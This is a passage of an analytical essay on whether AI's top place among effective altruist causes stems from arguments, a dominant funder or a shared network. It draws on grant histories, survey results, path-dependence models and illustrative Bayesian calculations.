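The new commitment nearly doubles the total Coefficient Giving had previously committed to GiveWell's recommendations over a decade. Those earlier commitments averaged a little over $100 million a year, while AI received $351 million in 2025 alone.

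The July decision doesn't show that Coefficient Giving now considers AI less important. The funder calls the extra money a "one-off surge", made mainly in anticipation of later giving by Good Ventures and other donors. It thinks global health funders usually do the most good by spreading their spending over time and funding the best opportunities each year. Charities also need time to hire people and expand into new regions.

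Another part of the reasoning is that advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health charities, so it is better to spend a fixed health budget soon. Someone who takes AI more seriously might therefore give more to malaria prevention this year. Good Ventures has also long preferred to spend faster, and by December 2025 its available assets had risen by about 50% in two years, according to Coefficient Giving.

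Coefficient Giving also lowered its standard for health grants. It used to look for projects that could save a year of healthy life for about $50, but will now pay about $100, as it did in 2022–23. Spending on global health is rising while the expected benefit of the last dollar falls, so a larger budget is poor evidence that the cause has become a higher priority. GiveWell was also convenient for giving away a lot of money quickly, because its staff choose the grants and many of the programmes can expand.

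AI's total has risen quickly for some of the same reasons. In March Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because his staff might spend their time creating new organisations that could use more money later. By September Coefficient Giving was on track to nearly triple its AI giving. It cited faster AI progress and the possible wave of new donations, which it wanted AI safety groups to be ready for.

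Ranking causes by budget also has a more general problem. Berger writes that the organisation has tried to make the last dollar do equal good within each cause and sometimes across causes. If it succeeded across causes, each budget would depend on how many good projects were available, so a very important problem with few good projects could get less money than a less important one with many.

A wider count puts AI further ahead. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and an expected total near or above $1 billion for 2026. The private AI safety funders in the earlier count gave about $508 million in 2025, or 1.2 times GiveWell's total, and may give $1.85 billion in 2026, or about 1.9 times. This comparison overstates AI's lead because the AI count includes nearly all the large private funders, while GiveWell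 is only one of the movement's channels for global health.

The surge may not last either. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) extends the faster pace into 2027 but warns that the expected donations could be much larger than planned or close to nothing. If they don't arrive, AI could easily regain its lead in 2027 even if no one at Coefficient Giving changes their view of which problem matters more.

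| Measure | Date | AI's place | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' average ratings | 2024 | Level with global health | AI's rating up since 2022 |
| Highly engaged members' priorities | 2024 | Ahead of global health | Already ahead in 2022 |
| Members' division of resources | December 2023 to January 2024 | Second, with 23.2% against 29.7% for global health | No comparable later figure |
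| Leaders' division of resources | 2024 | First, with 26.8% | Smaller lead than in 2023, but the questions and invitees differed |
| 80,000 Hours' list | Early 2026 | First and second | First since 2016, now with more AI problems listed |
| Centre for Effective Altruism's attention | August 2024 | More than any other cause | Robinson expected AI to stay ahead |
| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2026, expected | About level with global health | AI's total up, its lead down |

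## What happened to other causes when their funding changed

Support for other causes has only loosely tracked their funding. Interest in whether AI systems might be sentient grew after Good Ventures declined to fund work on it, and AI's rating rose after FTX's money disappeared. Nuclear security's rating fell in the EA Survey after a major foundation left the field, though few effective altruists depended on that foundation. Ratings for biosecurity and animal welfare moved in opposite directions between 2022 and 2024, and it isn't clear that either change followed funding.

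These cases help test whether people follow money or apply the movement's criteria when they rank causes, because the donors mostly left for reasons that had little to do with the evidence for each cause. If people follow money, a cause that loses a major donor should fall in the rankings, but if they apply the criteria, it should rise slightly because it has become more neglected.

### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

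In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, stop entering new ones. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. Good Ventures said that expanding so quickly had overstretched its leaders, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

The announcement didn't list the sub-causes, but a commenter on Berger's forum post about it, *An update from Good Ventures*, named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds. Another commenter feared that the foundation was cutting animal work to pay for AI. Someone replied that the farm animal budget would not change and that some of the abandoned work was related to AI.

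Berger described digital minds as a possible new focus that his staff had wanted to explore, so Good Ventures declined to enter the field rather than withdrawing from it. But in the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Rethink Priorities reported what it thought was a significant loss of funding for work on digital sentience. It had replaced some of the money but had no long-term commitments.

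Other donors stepped in within a year. In May 2025 Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund launched the Digital Sentience Consortium, which offered research fellowships, career-change fellowships and project grants. In the announcement, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, Longview's Zach Freitas-Groff thought only a few dozen people were working on these questions full-time. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* describes a growing field by the end of that year, with two new nonprofits and a conference in Berkeley. Good Ventures became open to funding the subject again in October 2025, about 16 months after ruling it out. Longview's *Request for Proposals* (2026) then invited another round of applications, due by July 2026.

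So interest didn't fade, probably in large part because of AI companies. Anthropic hired a researcher to work on AI welfare, let its models end distressing conversations, and devoted 22 of the 123 pages of Claude 4's model card to whether the model might matter morally. People who heard about the subject this way could have become interested regardless of what Good Ventures did. The new donors, Longview and Macroscopic, are also close to the movement, so this case fits the network explanation at least as well as the reasons explanation.

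Wild animal research fared worse. Open Philanthropy had supplied about half of the Wild Animal Initiative's annual budget of roughly $4 million. According to Shorb's *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, by early October 2024 the Navigation Fund had made a non-binding commitment to support, through 2026, all the regular grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme could no longer fund. For Shorb's organisation, the Wild Animal Initiative, this meant about $1 million for the second half of 2026, because its Open Philanthropy grant ran until June of that year.

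The Wild Animal Initiative kept its budget fairly steady. *Funding priorities for Wild Animal Initiative in 2026* puts it at $3.8 million for 2025, with a target of $4.1 million for 2026. But *Wild Animal Initiative 2024 review and 2025 plans* shows that the organisation planned to cut the money it passed on to other researchers from $2 million to $670,000, well before Open Philanthropy's payments were due to end, because it wasn't sure it could sustain the programme. Shorb had expected cuts like this to drastically reduce the number of people joining the field. If he was right, a funder's exit might lower a cause's standing only years later, when there are fewer researchers to argue for it.

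The EA Survey's main ratings don't list wild animals or digital minds as separate causes, but it includes questions about related beliefs. Ballan reports that agreement that insects may be sentient and that digital minds will be important in the future rose between 2022 and 2024, though only by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The 2024 survey was open in December, six months after the announcement. Members hadn't lost interest by then, but it was early to look for an effect.

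Moskovitz's comments on Berger's post give the money explanation some support. Relying on Habryka's sense of how people at Open Philanthropy felt, he accepted that his decisions were having an unintended "chilling effect". This fits the claim that people adjust to what the main funder seems to want. But Moskovitz also wrote that he had deferred "for a really long time" on areas where he lacked conviction, such as insect welfare. So until 2024, the staff could evidently get money for causes that their main donor doubted.

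### The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, had funded work on nuclear weapons for about four decades when it announced in 2021 that it would stop. By its own estimate, it supplied around 45% of philanthropic funding for civil society groups in the field. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* explains that the programme was always meant to be temporary, and that a review had concluded it would not meet its ambitious goals in time.

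The MacArthur Foundation committed a last $30 million to nuclear work for 2021–2023, and its *Nuclear Challenges* reports that it made its final grants in 2022. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) expected the foundation's departure to leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even with new funders such as Longview.

Nuclear security was already one of the lower-rated causes in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*. Later write-ups give conflicting accounts of what happened next. Elsey and Moss's report on the 2022 *EA Survey* describes a large rise from 2020 to 2022 and suggests the war in Ukraine as a possible reason. Ballan's summary of the 2024 results says most causes peaked around 2020 and nuclear security declined afterwards. The full 2024 write-up lists the war in Ukraine among the likely reasons for the 2020 peak, but Russia's full-scale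 invasion began in February 2022, so nuclear security's rating probably peaked that year.

If so, the rating rose after MacArthur announced its exit, while its last grants were still funding work, and had fallen by December 2024, about a year after the programme ended. This timing fits the money explanation fairly well.

It is hard to see how MacArthur's money could have influenced the people who answered the survey. It paid for work such as policy studies, fellowships and public education, and few effective altruists can have depended on it. MacArthur's exit could have affected them indirectly if it left fewer nuclear experts to publish research and hire people. In Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, grantees said that the nuclear field faced the most acute problems of the four MacArthur was leaving. But the end of a nuclear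 programme can't explain why climate change and mental health also fell in the survey. A simpler possible explanation is that the shock of the invasion wore off.

The reasons explanation does not easily account for the fall either. Nuclear security had become more neglected, and an evaluation for the MacArthur Foundation found that the foundation's nuclear programme had ended "at a sensitive moment", so anyone applying the movement's criteria had grounds to rate nuclear security higher. Perhaps AI had come to seem so urgent that respondents rated other dangers lower by comparison.

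### Biosecurity and animal welfare from 2022 to 2024

In 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, only 6% of respondents called biosecurity the top priority, up from 4% the year before. Its average rating rose sharply by 2022, when half of respondents considered it a near-top priority. The decline by 2024 looks modest, since 47% still called it a near-top priority and another 15% called it the top one. Animal welfare's rating kept rising from 2022 to 2024, when it joined the highest-rated causes for the first time.

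Open Philanthropy's grants don't obviously explain the difference. Coefficient Giving reports biosecurity totals starting with $30 million in 2024, so they can't show whether grants fell along with the rating. If grants held steady or grew after 2022, the fall in biosecurity's rating is evidence against the money explanation. The main confounder is COVID-19, which was a much fresher memory in 2022. Biosecurity grants rose to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026, too late to affect the 2024 survey.

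In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave 5.6 times as much to AI as to biosecurity, yet 62% of respondents rated biosecurity a top or near-top priority, compared with about 70% for AI. The gap would probably be wider if members' ratings closely followed the grants.

Funding for animal welfare probably grew for most of the period. Shorb wrote that Open Philanthropy had gradually increased and broadened its support for wild animal work since 2019, and Moskovitz said in 2024 that the number of small farm animal areas kept growing. Good Ventures withdrew only six months before the survey. Animal welfare's higher rating is consistent with the idea that funding raises a cause's rating. But the rating has been climbing since 2015, and greater confidence that insects are sentient may also have helped.

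Members also seem to want animals to get more than funders give them. In the supplementary survey of December 2023 and January 2024, respondents said they would give 18.7% of the movement's resources to farm animals and 5.1% to wild animals. The combined 23.8% was slightly more than AI's 23.2%, though Moss noted that the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents do not seem to have taken their priorities straight from funders' budgets, because they gave animal welfare and AI larger shares, and global health a smaller share, than each had in an estimate of actual spending in 2019.

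A reader of the 2022 results objected to taking them at face value. By one estimate, Open Philanthropy supplied 72% of the money for building the movement, and most of it went to longtermist causes. The reader wasn't surprised that these causes had many supporters, and found it more striking that global health still ranked first. Moss replied that one couldn't simply adjust the ratings for funding. He expected each additional dollar to have less influence, and he suspected that much of the shift towards longtermist causes came from the support of the movement's leading figures, which was partly independent of funding.

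### The collapse of FTX's Future Fund

The Future Fund was briefly a large second source of money for AI work, until FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. That year's EA Survey ran before many people had time to lose a grant or change careers. Two years later, AI's average rating was higher.

AI's rating went up even though a great deal of money vanished in a scandal. This is some evidence against the money explanation, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and excitement and alarm about AI could easily have outweighed any effect of the lost money.

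FTX's collapse also left Open Philanthropy more dominant. The money explanation is about dependence on one funder, not total spending, so someone who believes it could argue that AI's rating rose just when it should have. Moskovitz described the change similarly in the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, writing that "it felt like plurality was happening" when FTX appeared and that he became fixated on the lack of other donors once it had gone. But this defence of the money explanation would fit either outcome, because if AI's rating had fallen, the same person could have attributed the fall to the missing money.

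The survey's authors suggest that the loss of funds may have affected ratings more generally, since most causes declined after their peak. This is plausible because the survey asks how many resources each cause deserves, and it is easier to say that almost every cause deserves a lot when money seems plentiful than when it is scarce. Their dates don't quite fit, though, because they say FTX and related events reduced the available funds from 2021 onwards, and FTX didn't collapse until late 2022.

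A general funding shortage also can't explain why only AI and animal welfare rose in the ratings after 2022. The Future Fund had supported both biosecurity and AI, so the two fields lost the same donor at the same time, but only biosecurity's rating fell.

### How much these cases can settle

| Cause | Funding change | Change in standing | Time between | Main confounder | Bearing on the money explanation |
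|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Good Ventures ruled it out in June 2024 | Interest grew | 6–18 months | AI companies' own interest | Weakly against |
| Nuclear security | MacArthur's programme ended in 2023 | Down between 2022 and 2024 | About a year | The war in Ukraine | Weakly in favour |
| Biosecurity | $30M in 2024, with no earlier total to compare | Down between 2022 and 2024 | Unknown | COVID-19 | Unclear |
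| Animal welfare | Probably grew until mid-2024 | Up between 2022 and 2024 | Same years | A rise that began in 2015 | Slightly in favour |
| AI | The Future Fund closed in November 2022 | Up by 2024 | Two years | ChatGPT | Against, unless dominance matters more than total money |

Even a unanimous result would have been weak evidence. If each cause were as likely to move against its funding as with it, five independent cases would all agree one time in sixteen. The five cases here aren't independent, because most rely on the same two surveys.

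None of these cases closely matches the allegation about AI either. Critics say that a dominant funder inside the movement keeps AI on top, and no cause here lost a funder like that for long. Other donors covered much of what Good Ventures stopped funding, MacArthur was outside the movement, and FTX was never the main funder. At most, the cases are evidence about what keeps a cause highly ranked rather than how it first got there.

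Concern for a cause can also affect its funding. Moss thinks that funding and influence obviously affect each other. For example, Open Philanthropy's staff may have found more animal projects to support because they and other effective altruists had come to care more about animals. The grants and the rating would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

Biosecurity should be a better test of the money explanation. Its grants from Coefficient Giving have grown at least fivefold since 2024, so if the explanation is right, its rating should rise in the next EA Survey. A further fall would be fairly strong evidence against the explanation. A rise would be harder to interpret, because fear of AI-assisted biological weapons could have increased both the grants and members' concern.

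## What a lasting rank can show about its original cause

If AI keeps its rank after Coefficient Giving's share of the funding falls sharply, that will be fairly weak evidence about what put AI first. A ranking can outlast its original cause, and AI's rapid progress since 2022 would probably have kept it near the top whatever that cause was. On plausible numbers, someone undecided between arguments and money as the cause should be about 58% confident that it was arguments after seeing AI keep its rank.

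People who think the funder's critics are wrong would like to reason as follows:

1. One funder dominated AI safety while AI rose to the top of the ranking.
2. That dominance has ended.
3. AI is still at the top.
4. If the dominance had caused the ranking, AI would have fallen once the dominance ended.
5. So the dominance did not cause the ranking.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is too early to assert two of them. Coefficient Giving's share of private funding was about 69% in 2025, and the 54% expected for 2026 would still be a majority. The latest ratings from ordinary members date from 2024, before the share began to fall. A survey in a year or two could provide ratings from after the decline began.

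The premise that AI would have fallen depends on what kind of cause the money was, so more data can't fix it. *The Logic of Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences*, an article on method, lists five kinds of cause that historians use, and several of them are only part of what produces an outcome. For example, an electrical fault can cause a fire only if something flammable is nearby, and a dropped match could have started the same fire. Open Philanthropy's money may have been a similar cause. Perhaps AI reached the top because there was both a rich funder and a community that already found the arguments interesting, and neither would have been enough alone.

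### Originating and sustaining causes

An originating cause first produces a ranking, and a sustaining cause keeps it in place. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe drew a similar distinction between historical and constant causes in *Constructing Social Theories* (1968). A historical cause acts once and starts a pattern that then reproduces itself, while a constant cause sustains the outcome by acting again every year.

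It can be hard to tell a legacy from the effect of a constant cause. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, give the example of Latin American countries where workers went on strike unusually often. This could be a legacy of how governments first brought trade unions into politics. But miners and oil workers in isolated export areas were also prone to strike, and in some countries these industries were a large part of the economy year after year. They treat a constant cause like this as a rival to any explanation based on a legacy.

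The money explanation has a constant version and a historical version. In the constant version, AI stays on top because Coefficient Giving keeps paying people who say it should, and they would gradually leave if the payments stopped. In the historical version, Open Philanthropy's commitment in 2016 drew people into AI safety, and those people then ranked AI first, advised newcomers to do the same and hired the ones who agreed. A fall in the funder's share tests only the constant version, because under the historical version AI would be expected to keep its rank for years.

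But a critic who falls back on the historical version can no longer support the complaint that people keep quiet because they fear for their funding. That complaint is about the present, so it depends on the constant version.

The reasons explanation also has two forms. The arguments of 2016 could have started the ranking, and later progress in AI is a constant cause that gives people a new reason each year to rank AI highly. That progress could sustain the ranking even if money started it.

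### How an early push can last

Economists use the term path dependence when a small early event can determine a lasting outcome. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Random events can lock the whole economy into one technology, which isn't necessarily the best. Railway gauges are a simple case, because a gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*.

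Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The proportions of red and black settle at values that nobody can predict in advance, and the early draws affect them most.

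This matters for a dominant funder because an early gift can change the expected outcome far more than a later gift or withdrawal of the same size. In this process, the expected final share of red balls always equals the current share. Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one black. If a donor adds a red ball then, the expected final share of red rises from 50% to 67%. If the donor waits until the urn holds 50 of each colour, the same gift raises it only to 50.5%. If the donor gives at the start and takes one red ball back when 67 of the urn's 100 balls are red, the expected final share stays at about 67%.

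Open Philanthropy made its first grants when very few people worked on AI safety, so those grants could have had a large effect that a later withdrawal would not undo. But the balls in the urn model do not differ in quality, whereas people compare causes partly on the evidence. The model therefore shows only that an early push could have produced a lasting rank.

Sceptics about path dependence set a stricter standard for lock-in. An essay hosted by FindLaw reserves the term for cases where a better alternative exists, people know about it and switching would take little money or effort. A donor can switch from AI to malaria with one bank transfer, although a researcher who has spent ten years on AI alignment can't switch so easily. But people disagree about whether malaria is the better choice. Anyone who calls AI's rank a lock-in in this sense therefore first has to show that another cause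 is better, which the funding history can't establish.

Pierson thinks mistakes last longer in politics than in markets. A firm that makes a bad product soon loses customers, but political goals are hard to measure, results can take decades, and people tend to fit new information into the "mental maps" they already have. Work on AI risk is closer to politics, because grantmakers can't count the AI catastrophes their grants averted the way a health charity can estimate the deaths its bed nets prevent. If effective altruists had ranked AI too high or too low, they might take a long time to find out.

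### What could keep AI on top

Pierson expects a path-dependent pattern to change when new conditions disrupt whatever has been reproducing it. At least five things could sustain AI's high rank without a dominant funder.

| What remains | How it could keep AI's rank up | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | People who have spent years learning AI safety work would lose much of that investment by changing cause | Jobs in other causes that use the same skills |
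| Institutions | Research groups, courses and fellowships devoted to AI keep recruiting, whoever pays for them | Closures, or a change of mission |
| Reputations | Well-known members have argued for AI in public, and newcomers trust them | Some of those members changing their minds in public |
| Recruitment of the like-minded | Organisations hire people who share their priorities, and AI's prominence attracts people who already worry about it | Hiring from outside the movement, or a wave of newcomers who care about something else |
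| Expectations | People choose AI because they expect others to fund it and work on it | A crash in AI companies' shares, or donors who don't keep their pledges |

Arthur found that expectations can make lock-in worse, because people choose a technology partly by guessing what later users will choose. The money that Anthropic's shareholders have pledged could affect career choices in the same way.

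80,000 Hours no longer investigates problems unrelated to AI, which shows how an institution can preserve a ranking. It would do this whether money or argument had first persuaded it, and the same is true of the other mechanisms in the table. Finding these mechanisms at work therefore doesn't show what started them.

Collier and Munck note that even a pattern that is very likely to reproduce itself at each step quickly becomes less likely to survive as the steps add up. A ranking with a 95% chance of lasting each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. At 90% a year, the chance is only 35%. AI has topped 80,000 Hours' list since 2016, so momentum alone would have needed a little luck to keep it there for the whole decade. But Open Philanthropy kept funding AI safety throughout that decade, so AI's rank has hardly begun to depend on momentum alone.

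### How much the rank's survival should change anyone's mind

How strongly evidence favours one explanation over another depends on how much more likely the evidence is under the first than under the second. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio to give the odds afterwards. All the probabilities in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose someone thinks arguments and money are equally likely to have put AI first. Suppose also that AI has a 95% chance of keeping its rank after the funder's share falls if arguments put it there, and a 70% chance if money did, because of the staff, institutions and habits the money left behind. If AI then keeps its rank, the odds in favour of arguments rise from even to 0.95/0.70, or 1.36 to 1, which is a probability of 58%.

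If the share barely fell, the money explanation also predicts that AI will keep its rank, so the 70% should be closer to 90%. The probability of the arguments explanation then rises only to 51%. The situation so far is closer to this case.

A fall in AI's rank would be much more informative. With the original numbers, it would lower the probability that arguments put AI first from 50% to 14%.

AI's progress weakens the test further. Suppose AI ranked first because of money, and the funder's share then fell sharply. Many people might still keep AI at the top because they had used the new models or read about AI agents breaking into a company's systems. If progress would prevent 80% of the falls in rank that would otherwise have happened, the chance of AI keeping its rank rises from 70% to 94% on the money explanation, and from 95% to 99% on the arguments explanation. If the two explanations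 started out equally likely, AI keeping its rank would then raise the probability of the arguments explanation from 50% to only 51%, even though the share had fallen.

Waiting longer would help tell the explanations apart, as long as Coefficient Giving's share stayed low. If the original 95% and 70% are the chances of the rank lasting two years under each explanation, and the yearly chances stay the same, each further year the rank lasts is more evidence for the explanation with the 95% chance.

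| Situation | Chance AI keeps its rank if arguments put it first | Chance if money did | Probability of arguments if AI keeps its rank | Probability of arguments if AI falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share falls a lot | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Share barely falls | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Share falls a lot, but AI progresses fast | 99% | 94% | 51% | 14% |
| Share stays low for five years | 88% | 41% | 68% | 17% |
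| Share stays low for ten years | 77% | 17% | 82% | 21% |

The rows for five and ten years leave out AI progress, so they are probably too optimistic about what waiting would reveal.

If the new donors come from the same circle as the old one, AI is about as likely to keep its rank under the network explanation as under the arguments explanation. Someone who starts with a third of their confidence in each of the three explanations, and gives AI the same 95% chance of keeping its rank under the network explanation, ends up at about 37% for arguments, 37% for the network and 27% for money. As long as the donors all know each other, AI's rank can't show whether arguments or the network explain it, however long AI stays on top.

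AI progress should count in favour of the arguments, since the people who worried early predicted it, but this evidence is separate from AI's lasting rank. It is mainly evidence that those people reasoned well, not that the rest of the movement followed their reasoning. Good arguments could have persuaded the funder, and the funder's money could then have persuaded everyone else. In that case the critics would be right about how the ranking spread, even though the funder was right about AI.

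### Why six funders may count as little more than one

Several large funders now support AI safety, and a defender of the ranking might argue that they are unlikely all to be wrong. The strength of this argument depends on how likely they are to make the same mistakes. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can drop very rapidly.

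In the simplest case, n equally accurate funders each estimate how important AI is, and r is the average correlation between their errors. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error by n. With correlated errors, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number of independent funders is therefore

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Six funders with a correlation of 0.8 count as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.8), or 1.2 independent funders. Adding more funders with the same correlation can never raise that number above 1.25. If the correlation were 0.3, the six would count as 2.4.

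The correlation that matters is between the funders' errors, not their conclusions. Six people who look out of the window and agree that it is raining may not have influenced each other. Funders' errors are correlated if they rely on the same advisers, read the same reports or learned about AI from the same friends, because a mistake in one of those sources would mislead them all. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI safety funders, and 0.8 may be too high, but it is unlikely to be close to zero because many of them share advisers and evaluators.

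Under this formula, five funders with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent ones. A sixth whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add 1.0 if one weighted the evidence properly, nearly as much as the other five together. Schmidt Sciences is the closest to such a funder, though it doesn't rank AI safety first.

Grantees who want a second opinion face a similar problem. An organisation that Coefficient Giving rejects may have five other funders to ask, but if those funders tend to make the same mistakes, it has far fewer than five independent chances to get a bad decision corrected.

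### Where a ranking came from and whether it is right

Critics who trace AI's rank to a rich donor usually want people to trust the ranking less. The EA Forum's *Debunking argument* page describes this kind of argument, which appeals to a belief's origin to undermine its justification. Logic textbooks often call such reasoning the genetic fallacy.

Klement (2002) argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that the textbooks treat genetic reasoning too simply. He agrees that a bad origin rarely shows that a belief is false. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions. A funder who picked AI by shaking one could still have picked the world's most important problem.

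But a bad origin does matter when people use a belief's popularity as evidence for it. A newcomer to effective altruism might reason that so many careful people would not have ranked AI first unless it were the top problem. According to Klement, it is fair to answer this reasoning with a better explanation of why those people agree. If money explains their agreement at least as well, the newcomer loses that reason for ranking AI first but keeps any others.

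*Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) points out that someone who has a proof that there is no largest prime number needn't care whether they were drunk when they first came to believe it. Effective altruists have no such proof for AI's rank. They rely on probability judgments that nobody can check directly, so it matters more who made those judgments and what influenced them.

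However, donors deciding what to fund now can often ignore the history. Pierson borrows an example from the sociologist George Homans, about a navy that wants to know whether a ship will set off magnetic mines. The ship's magnetic charge comes from countless small events over its lifetime, but the navy can just measure the charge. Similarly, donors need to know why effective altruists began to worry about AI only if they can't assess the present evidence themselves and have to trust other people's assessments.

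The hardest case is someone who has studied the arguments but suspects that their surroundings influenced how convincing they seemed. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had this worry about his own education. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) recounts that Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between analytic truths (roughly, those true by definition) and synthetic ones, while Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments.

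Vavova thinks people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason to think they are mistaken, and that this reason must be independent of the belief and the arguments for it. Cohen should have become less confident, because he had no independent reason to think Oxford was better at finding the truth. He could not simply reply that the distinction was sound and that he had been lucky to go to Oxford.

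Highly engaged effective altruists are in a similar position, since they rate AI higher than less engaged members do. They can't dismiss the worry that their friends and employers shaped their view by saying that AI really is dangerous and the influence luckily pointed them in the right direction. Their longer experience of comparing causes would be an independent reason to trust them more, but their salaries probably depend more on Coefficient Giving, which would be an independent reason to trust them less.

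A bare possibility of influence is not enough to create this problem. In one of Vavova's examples, people in an experiment read some data and become convinced that pet therapy works, then learn there was a 50% chance that hidden images had primed them to misread the data. They should worry, but someone who knows only that priming was possible doesn't need to. A critic who says only that money might have influenced the movement has raised a bare possibility. The 2023 survey of the movement's leaders provides more than that, because they reported some deference to Open Philanthropy.

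Even then, giving up the belief may be the wrong response. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief causes reasonable worry but doesn't justify abandoning the belief. He argues that people in such cases have a reason to try to settle the worry. An effective altruist could spend a month on the best case for another cause, for example, or ask a well-informed outsider to go through the argument.

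A ranking that began with honest argument can also be wrong. The argument may have contained a mistake, or it may have been right in 2016 and gone out of date as AI safety became less neglected. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises readers to give technical arguments priority over speculation about motives. Because "reversed stupidity is not intelligence", it also advises them to doubt everything they learned from a source that has become suspect, without rejecting it outright.

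### Observations that would separate the explanations better

AI's overall rank is a poor test because so many things affect it at once. Researchers could learn more from evidence about particular people and organisations:

- Dated records of why outside funders entered AI safety. Board papers and emails from before a foundation's first grant would show whom it consulted and what convinced it. A foundation that acted on its own scientists' advice would support the reasons explanation. One that acted after a friend at Coefficient Giving suggested it would support the network explanation. Interviews years later would be less reliable.
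- Panel data, meaning repeated answers from the same people, on those whose funder changed. Researchers could compare them with similar people who kept the same funder. Both groups would have seen the same progress in AI, so it could not explain a difference between them.
- Near misses among grant applicants. People who narrowly won a grant and people who narrowly missed one probably had similar views beforehand. If the winners rated AI higher two years later, the money would be a likely reason. This would mostly reveal what sustains people's priorities, since anyone who applies for an AI grant already cares about AI.
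- The order of events in local groups and small organisations. Many of them first received money in different years. If interest in AI usually rose before the first grant, the money probably followed the interest. Old newsletters, reading lists and forum posts could help to show this. They are among the few sources that could reveal how the ranking began, which no future survey can do.
- An experiment on deference. Researchers could give members the same evidence about several causes, and tell a randomly chosen half how Coefficient Giving divides its money. If that half ranked the causes more like the funder does, members would be deferring to it. They might be doing so out of trust, not financial need, so researchers should also check whether the effect was larger among people who hoped for a grant.
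- A long pause in AI progress while Coefficient Giving kept spending, which should lower AI's rank if the reasons explanation is right but not if the money explanation is. Nobody can arrange this, but researchers who had surveyed members beforehand could make good use of it.

The panel data could be considerably more informative than another year of AI staying on top. Suppose people who stop depending on Coefficient Giving have a 70% chance of showing a clear drop in their ratings of AI relative to the comparison group if the money explanation is right, and a 15% chance if the arguments explanation is right. Starting from even odds, finding no drop would raise the probability of the arguments explanation to 74%, while finding one would raise the probability of the money explanation to 82%. These numbers are also illustrative, and a small sample would make either result less convincing.

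Such a study would be difficult mainly because only Coefficient Giving knows which applicants it nearly funded, and people who fear losing their grants may not answer honestly unless they trust the researchers to protect their identities. Rethink Priorities is the obvious organisation to run it, since it already surveys the movement, but it has depended on Good Ventures for some of its funding.
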